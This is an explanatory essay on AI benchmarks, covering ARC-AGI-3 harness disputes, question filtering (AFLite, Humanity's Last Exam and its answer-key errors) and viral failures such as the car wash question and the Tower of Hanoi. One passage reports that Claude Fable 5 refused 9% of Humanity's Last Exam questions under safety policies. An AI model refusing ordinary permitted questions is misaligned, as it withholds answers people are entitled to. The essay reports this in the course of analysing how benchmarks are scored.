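The Decoder reported launch scores of 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's paper, dated April, gives 0.40% and 0.50%, which reverses their order. Differences this small probably mean little, and all the models scored close to zero.

Scores stayed low through the spring, when GPT-5.5 got 0.4%. On 9 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described this as far above other AI systems but far below people, and said the whole gap might disappear once models had better memory. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

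By September the foundation was reporting results from two set-ups, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also uses the model maker's features to preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
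|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal, summarising the foundation's December results, gives Fable 5.2's standard score as 81.2%, while Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November. Either figure is the highest in the standard-score column. ARC Prize's results table has only one score for the model, 97.72%, and doesn't name the harness, but a score that far above both reported figures must come from an adapter.

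ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Kamradt said in OpenAI's announcement that the model had in effect reached human level on the test.

That is true of actions but not of cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each win, or around $20 per successful attempt. People would still have been far ahead on a measure of efficiency that included money.

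Contest entries also improved. Tufa Labs, a research company that had won the 2025 preview, won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card.

### The dispute over the harness

The foundation originally refused to use a harness for official scores. It gave every model no tools and the same short prompt, which said that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win. *ARC-AGI-3* compares a model taking the test to a person who walks into the testing centre with no preparation. In the foundation's view, a good harness contains the intelligence of the engineers who built it, and a real AGI wouldn't need their help.

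The foundation had some evidence for its position. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to new games.

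But the game with the 97.1% score wasn't among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the harness apparently did carry over in that case. With the harness, Opus 4.6 could also play very well a game that it had completely failed on its own. The foundation accepted part of this point, since it cited the same result to show that reading the grids as text wasn't what held the models back.

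Running a model "without a harness" still requires software to pass moves and grids back and forth, and the details of that software turned out to matter.

ARC Prize first looked for the causes of failure in the models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a winning strategy for every public game and had AI coding tools compare it step by step with the models' reasoning. That analysis prompted OpenAI's researchers to go through GPT-5.6 Sol's games. They also saw the model dwell on each move and make little progress, but they traced much of its confusion to the software.

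After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and discoveries behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

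Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create a "potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as the foundation clearly reports the settings and the cost.

The standard set-up had also been changing. When the foundation published a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, it reworded its prompt to invite models to pass notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

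Meanwhile, other developers were getting high scores from models that did badly on the official leaderboard. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program. The model checks the program against everything that has happened so far, revises it and uses it to plan. Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, the developers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95% with a harness that keeps the history in an external log.

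Scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human games. But Schema and the Strands harness don't replay human games, and their results agree with OpenAI's. All of them gave the model a better record of what had happened or what it had worked out. Frieder's contest entry did something similar by having agents write confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files, though it included many other design choices. Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and colleagues won first place in the foundation's 2026 paper competition for letting a model search its complete history with code.

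The results for GPT-6 Astra also point to memory. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, much of the extra reasoning probably went into rediscovering what the model had already found out. The 96.7% suggests that a good record of the game matters a lot even when there is little private reasoning to preserve.

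Better memory explains only part of the rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9%, and as TNW points out, many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points, in two months. The adapter added another 37 points.

ARC Prize says Astra turns unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invents its own shorthand for tracking them. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had already begun to translate games into algebra. These models were doing on their own some of what Schema had made earlier models do. The foundation's April paper had predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products.

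The standard harness measures how well models play when they all have the same limited memory aid. This makes it useful for comparing models, though it favours those that are good at writing notes to themselves. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 10 points with the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapters.

The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves and would presumably have played much worse if they couldn't. However, the foundation can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it has to rely on the company's service to handle it. The adapter score is also useful to an organisation that wants to know what a product can do, since customers can use the same settings.

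It is reasonable to count deciding what to remember as part of intelligence, in which case the standard harness tests a real ability. But a low score would then show a weakness in note-taking under unusual conditions, which is much narrower than a lack of general intelligence.

### Did the gap measure the distance to AGI?

The foundation intends the scores to measure the "residual gap" to AGI. If they did, AI had almost the whole gap left to close in March and had closed it by September or November. The foundation doesn't believe that, and is working on another test.

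The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and people also depended on how the model was run and which human baseline was used. On the same public games, it was 87 points behind with the official harness and the upper-median baseline, but about 10 points behind with OpenAI's two settings and the average tester as the baseline.

The gap also changes with the type of task, as it did for o3 on the first two tests. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9%, so they look about equally close to human ability. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet scores 72.44%. Different harnesses may explain some of that difference, but it is hard to see how both tests could measure the same distance from human ability.

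A weaker version of the distance claim is more plausible. Models that scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 were often better at other long, unfamiliar tasks. Faisal reports that the organisers see the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration, in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. If they are right, the games tested something important that models lacked in March, and scores could help to rank models or show a trend without measuring how far any of them is from AGI.

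### A moving target

ARC Prize (2025) also made the closing claim and, like Chollet, limited it to tasks that are easy for people. The foundation's 2026 paper calls the gap "definitionally a moving target" that requires new tests as AI improves. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will aim at the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

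Defenders can call this honest tracking. The foundation doesn't rewrite its old tests when AI passes them, and it keeps the scores on its website. It said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean matching human efficiency on new games, averaged over the private set, and Kamradt acknowledged Astra's success within days. Software testers also look for the next bug when developers fix one, and nobody accuses them of moving the goalposts. Testers sometimes find no more bugs, and the foundation says that a similar failure to find new gaps would convince it.

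Tasks that humans can do and AI can't seem to be getting harder to find. AI took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-4 lasts only a few weeks, or if its designers can't find enough tasks for it, the foundation would have to take that seriously under its own definition of AGI.

The opposing answer is that the claim cannot fail in practice. The foundation chooses each new subject after seeing what AI has learned to do, and it has moved from puzzles to games to invention. It hasn't said how long or how widely it would search before giving up. A failed search could always be blamed on the designers' lack of imagination, so no result could refute "AI is not yet AGI". Scores also start again near zero with each new test, which makes it easy to forget how many earlier gaps have closed.

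Invention may also be awkward to test with this method. The April paper said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still far out of reach, but hardly any people can do that either. To keep its rule that tasks must be easy for humans, the foundation will need to find small inventions that ordinary people make readily and AI doesn't. If it tests inventions that only exceptional people can make, AI's failure will no longer show a gap between AI and people in general.

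The defenders have the stronger argument about the individual tests, because the prediction that AI would do badly on these 135 games could be proved wrong, and it was. The critics are more persuasive about AGI, since the claim that whatever gap remains is the distance to AGI can't be proved wrong in the same way until the foundation adds a stopping rule. For example, the foundation could give a fixed number of independent designers a year to find tasks that most people pass and the best AI fails, and commit beforehand to what it would conclude if they found none.

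## Test questions kept because AI models got them wrong

Other test-makers rely on AI failures more directly than the ARC Prize Foundation does. They give candidate questions to an AI model and keep the ones it gets wrong. This method, called selection on failure, became popular around 2018 to 2020, when language models began to outscore people on the standard tests, which left little room to measure further progress.

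Some test-makers filter an existing set of questions. Others have people write new questions with access to a model and keep only the ones it gets wrong.

### Filtering an existing set

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of common sense. It is meant to remove questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) shows why this matters for SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence picked the right label 72% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. The people who wrote the sentences had evidently left clues in the wording, so a model could score well without comparing the two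 sentences.

AFLite works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the set (a tenth, for SNLI) and put that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining questions at random into two groups. Train a very simple program, usually a linear classifier, to predict the answers in one group from the numbers, then let it predict the answers in the other.
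3. Repeat this with many random splits. A question's predictability score is the share of correct predictions for it, counting only the splits in which the program hadn't trained on it.
4. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided that they reach a chosen threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with the questions that are left. Stop when the set has shrunk to its target size or too few questions reach the threshold.

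For example, if the threshold is 0.75 and the simple program answers a question correctly in 18 of 20 tries, the question scores 0.9 and is a candidate for removal.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with RoBERTa, one of the strongest language models of the time, and retrained it on what remained. RoBERTa's score fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, while the human score fell only from 88.1% to 77.8%. RoBERTa went from leading people by 4.5 points to trailing them by about 15. The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's drop, since it still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size.

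There is good evidence that the filter removed real shortcuts. In a separate experiment with a milder filter, a model trained on the surviving third of SNLI was better than one trained on all of it at recognizing when one sentence doesn't follow from another despite sharing its words. On one type of these pairs, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 28% for the model trained on all of SNLI.

But a simple program can also predict an answer because the question is easy, since the numbers it works from contain much of what the language model has learned. Le Bras and colleagues accept that their filter may remove easy questions along with flawed ones. When they filtered ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the best model's accuracy dropped from 84.4% to 63.5%. The filter kept unusual pictures, such as a monarch butterfly's cocoon, and removed many similar ones. Which score is more useful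 depends on how often someone needs to label unusual pictures.

### How a 2-point AI lead becomes a 72-point human lead

A made-up test shows how much selecting questions can change the gap between human and AI scores. The test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. Models A and B each score 90%. People answer 90% of the other 980 questions correctly, which gives them 882 marks, or 88.2%.

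The test-maker now keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong. These include all 20 questions with a wrong answer key, because even a correct answer to those was marked wrong. The other 80 are A's real errors. B made half of those errors, so it gets 40 questions right. People still answer 90% of these 80 correctly, so they get 72 right.

| Questions used | Model A | Model B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
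| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 88.2% |
| The 100 that A failed | 0% | 40% | 72% |

A's score has gone from about 2 points above people's to 72 points below, though neither the models' abilities nor people's have changed. B now scores 40 points higher than A, and 20% of the test questions are faulty, up from 2%.

Removing the faulty questions wouldn't shrink the gap. A would still score 0% on the other 80, and people would score 90%. Choosing questions that a person failed would reverse the gap. If the test-maker kept the 118 questions failed by one person who scored 882, and A's real errors were unrelated to hers, A would get about 90 of them right and lead her by 76 percentage points.

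The example probably overstates the human score, because it assumes that people find the questions A got wrong no harder than the others. On SNLI, the human score fell by about 10 points after filtering, so questions that are hard for a model are probably somewhat harder for people too.

### What filtering did to 18 real models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions. They applied it to four datasets, two of sentence pairs and two of multiple-choice commonsense questions. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter and scored all 18 on the questions that remained. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the arithmetic of selecting questions is the same for larger models.

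On MNLI, a set similar to SNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would have given about 33%. Scores on the common-sense questions fell less.

The ranking of the models also became unstable. Nearly all the scores on the sentence-pair sets were between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. A model usually dropped several places when the filter was based on that model, as A did in the example.

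The filter also increased the share of disputed questions. Five people had labelled each sentence pair, and the original dataset kept a pair if at least three agreed. Stronger filtering models left a larger share of pairs on which the five had disagreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, a model could lose marks for an answer that a sensible person might give.

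They found similar signs in Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote new sentence pairs while a model tried to label them. The writers saw immediately whether the model was right, and they had an incentive to make it fail. RoBERTa was the model used in the second and third rounds, and it later scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds. Random guessing would score about 33%, so a lower score reflects how the writers chose the questions.

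Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters generally lowered the scores of all but the weakest models, so the surviving questions really were harder. But they advised against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that helped select it.

### Are the scores meaningless?

Samuel Bowman, who had worked on that study, judged such scores more harshly in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which argues that researchers often make AI systems look less capable than they are. If a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores 0%. This works on excellent and poor models alike, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability. Bowman therefore called absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

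Even a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority on a matter of judgment, so a test-maker could also give that person 0% by keeping only those questions. Because AFLite selects questions with simple classifiers, it doesn't guarantee a score of zero, but Bowman thought it could still distort a score by any amount.

He found published papers that ignored the problem. One used results from Adversarial NLI to claim that language models take no account of negation, without mentioning that the people who wrote the test questions had been looking for failures. The results supported only the much narrower claim that people had managed to write sentences with negation that certain models misread.

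Defenders of these tests can accept most of this criticism. Bowman agrees that the tests help researchers find a model's limits, and his argument leaves open whether they can be used to compare models. When models score 95% on all other tests, those tests can barely register an improvement, but a test made from the remaining 5% can show whether the next model fixes those errors. The starting score doesn't matter much for that purpose, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of overall ability.

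### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, 41% of which are in mathematics. Other questions include how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports and how to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

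Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first had to try each question on leading AI models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with a short written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model gave the right answer for bad reasons, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding options. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

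Specialists made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that AI models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Expert reviewers reduced these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose 2,500 public questions and a private set. The exam leaves out the roughly four in five attempts that failed, so they don't affect a model's score.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives initial scores of only 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and 8.5% for DeepSeek's R1. It describes the low scores as "partially by design". They aren't exactly zero because models answer inconsistently and may get a question right after failing it during screening. For the same reason, the article warns against treating small changes near zero as progress.

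R1's result is informative because it came out after the screening and played no part in it. If the questions had only caught the particular mistakes of the screening models, R1 should have had an advantage over them, as B had over A. It scored about the same as o1, which suggests that the questions were hard for the models of that time in general. (R1 can't read images, so it took only the text questions.)

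This also makes it more likely that the later rise in scores reflects real improvement. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports a gain of 30 points in one year. But developers have been able to see the public questions since the release, so the Nature article lists later models separately.

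Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* scores models on the exam's 2,158 questions without images. Each model answers each question once, and another model grades the answers. By late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. Vellum, a software company, quotes Anthropic's own figures of 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them for Fable 5.1.

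Models may lose some marks because they refuse to answer, not because they lack ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the exam's questions because of Anthropic's safety policies. A tester can mark such refusals as failures or let another model answer instead, which changes the score.

### Wrong answers in the key

Choosing questions that models got wrong selects those with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones, as in the example, and HLE's procedure made this likely. A question passed the model test if the models' answers didn't match the key, so one with a wrong key would nearly always pass, even if it was easy. If the key was wrong in 3% of the 70,000 attempts and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or about 16%. Expert review could remove some of them, but the organisers didn't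 expect reviewers to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading in light of published research, and released a smaller set of checked questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's organisers then ran their own review. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

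Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, have come closest to measuring how such errors affect models' scores. In *HLE-Verified*, they checked all 2,500 questions with the help of outside experts and AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs changed only the accompanying explanation, which isn't scored, so these counts don't mean that most of the answers were wrong.

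The repairs raised every tested model's score on the text questions by about 8 to 12 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its results on the other questions stayed about the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the exam (10 points divided by 38). The other models' figures imply between 24% and 29%. These shares are slightly higher than the fifth in the made-up test, though some of the changes were only to notation.

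After the repairs, GPT-5.2 and the six other models in the study's table all did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. This may be because some fairly easy questions had got into the exam only because their answer keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that the corrections favoured answers that models tend to give, since Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one clue to where the key was wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, but a check that used no AI would be more convincing.

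### A gap with a thousand specialists

The ARC-AGI designers checked that at least some ordinary people could solve each puzzle, and SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, also has scores from people. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) required AI models to fail its questions but didn't require anyone except a question's writer to know the answer. Its gap is therefore between AI and many specialists combined. Someone who can translate Palmyrene probably can't answer the question about hummingbird tendons, and someone who can answer either is unlikely to solve the mathematics questions.

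The human score is also uncertain. The Nature article's table of results lists only models. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but the organisers' review disputed 15.4% of the answers. If those answers are wrong, an expert who made no mistakes would score only about 85% on the exam as a whole. Some of the disputes may be the reviewers' own errors, though.

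HLE is the wrong kind of test for the existence claim because its questions aren't easy for people. Almost everyone would fail the hummingbird question, for example. The filtered sentence pairs are more relevant, since ordinary people still labelled most of them correctly while RoBERTa got more than a third wrong. These results and the evidence of shortcuts support the view that RoBERTa had learned much less about language than its 92.6% score suggested.

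Both kinds of test poorly support the claim that scores measure how far AI is from human ability. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above people on the unfiltered questions and 15 points below them on the filtered ones. On HLE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4%, so it can now answer about three-fifths of a set of questions that the models of 2024 mostly failed. That is a large and interesting improvement, but it doesn't mean that AI has covered three-fifths of the distance to expert knowledge, let alone to general intelligence, because the exam leaves out what the models of 2024 could already do.

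In their Nature article, HLE's organisers describe the exam as a test of structured academic problems and say that a high score alone would not suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. Scoring 100% on the original exam would also require a model to give some wrong answers, because the answer key contains errors.

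## Simple problems that strong models failed: letter counting, the car wash question and the Tower of Hanoi

Some problems far easier than those in Humanity's Last Exam did more than the exam to persuade the public that AI systems have no real intelligence. In 2024 chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry". In 2025 Apple's researchers reported that leading models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a classic toy puzzle, and in 2026 most models advised someone who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash. These failures were real, but they have different causes, and only the car wash failure looks much like a lack of common sense.

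### Letter counting and tokens

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o and other leading chatbots often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. It has three, which is easy for a person who can read to see.

A language model doesn't receive words as letters. Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, or tokens, and replaces each chunk with a number. GPT-4's tokenizer turns "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". When the word follows a space, as it does in most sentences, the whole word becomes one token. To count the r's, the model must recall the spelling it learned from its training text and then count. An English speaker is in a similar position when asked how many r's are in an unfamiliar word they have only heard.

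Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this explanation in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* by having models count letters in strings. Accuracy rose a lot when separators gave each letter its own token. The counting problem was the same, so the form of the input must have caused many of the errors.

Tokens only partly explain these failures. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found that models could usually tell which letters a word contained but had trouble mainly with letters that occur more than once. A model that answers immediately has to recall the spelling and count in one step. If it first writes the word out letter by letter, each letter becomes a separate token and the counting is easy. Models that reason before answering tend to do this without being told. OpenAI's first such model,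 o1, code-named Strawberry, correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" in a September 2024 demonstration.

The error is therefore better evidence about the models' input than about their reasoning. It also shows that the models of 2024 didn't recognise when they needed to work through a question slowly, which is a weakness, but a much smaller one than being unable to reason.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. Metz describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked various chatbots a similar question about a repair shop and got the same result. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash”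 LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

Tokenization can't explain this mistake, because answering the question doesn't require seeing individual letters. The models only had to infer that the car must be at the car wash.

The largest early test came from Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that the company made each model choose between "drive" and "walk" and explain why. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

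One of the 11 early successes, from Perplexity's Sonar, was a fluke. Its reason for driving the 50 metres was that this would pollute less than producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking. In all ten later runs, it gave much the same reasoning, but its answer was to walk.

Opper also used Rapidata, a firm that collects human responses, to ask 10,000 people the same question. Only 71.5% said drive. Some of the others surely clicked without reading, but random clicking could explain every wrong answer only if 57% of the participants did it, so some people probably made the same mistake as the models.

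The text around the question can also change the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with STAR, a set of instructions to go through the situation, task, action and result in turn. With STAR alone, the model correctly said to drive in all 100 trials. When STAR was part of a longer prompt like those used in commercial products, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and none of 20 with another.

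### What a correct answer shows

A model may also say "drive" without considering the car, simply because it favours the cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested whether models change their answer when the hidden condition is removed. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk.

They first measured how strongly seven downloadable models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance shouldn't have mattered to a model that understood the car had to come along, but all seven models' preferences changed with distance in much the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted their preferences only somewhat towards driving. Six still preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

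For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. In one version, an unstated condition rules out the convenient option, and in the other it doesn't. They kept 100 pairs on the basis of human ratings alone, before any model had seen them, so this set is free of selection on failure. Ten models then answered each version seven times. These are some of the results:

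| | Chose the cautious option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) A test with only the first kind of question would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 above people. On the pairs, it scored slightly lower than people because it sometimes saw an obstacle where there was none. The human scores are slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios stayed in the test. These trained and paid raters also did far better than the 10,000 people who answered the original question in a hurry.

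The models that Li and colleagues tested, which were current in July 2026, still had trouble with the car wash problem. They chose correctly 73% of the time when the hidden condition was that something had to be brought along, compared with at least 92% for other hidden conditions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

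Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, got much lower scores with 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. They surrounded each problem with numbers that made it look like a calculation task. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. But they chose requests that models had failed, to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

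Wu and colleagues found that models that had just failed could often state the underlying fact when asked about it without the task. They concluded that the failure was one of "elicitation, not competence". Whether that is right depends on what counts as competence. The models evidently know that a car wash needs a car, but common sense includes using such knowledge without a reminder. On 44% of the items, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then carried out the impossible request anyway, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge.

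### SimpleBench

A single viral question is an unreliable way to compare models, and companies can train on it once it is famous. SimpleBench is a larger, mostly private set of similar problems. Its 213 multiple-choice questions cover space, time and social situations, and include trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

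An early version of the Simple Bench site said that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models scored less than 50%, and called this a "reasoning deficit". Freethink went further in 2024, saying that the models failed because language models don't model reality. Of the first 13 models, o1-preview scored highest, at 41.7%. On the later SimpleBench leaderboard, GPT-4o has 17.8%, about what random guessing would give. GPT-4o mini has 10.7%, which is below chance and suggests that the wrong options misled it.

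| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| – | People | 83.7% |

The June result comes from a newsletter by Doroshenko, and the September one from a copy of the leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). That copy lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

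It is hard to say exactly when AI overtook people, because the human baseline comes from nine volunteers who each answered 25 questions. With 225 answers, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and differences between the volunteers make it wider. A lead of 2.9 points is well within that margin. However, the scores do show that a gap of about 42 points disappeared in two years, while companies were still building language models. Freethink had attributed that gap to something missing from language models in general.

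### The Illusion of Thinking

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In a simple method for *N* disks, the player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. This takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

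In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted to make the problems harder in small steps and check every move with a program. They compared models that reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, to versions that answer directly. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer.

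On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model failed completely on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, pointed out that its accuracy was below 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight.

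Two other findings made the paper seem more damaging. The models began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

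The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as the first author. It made three objections, which need separate answers.

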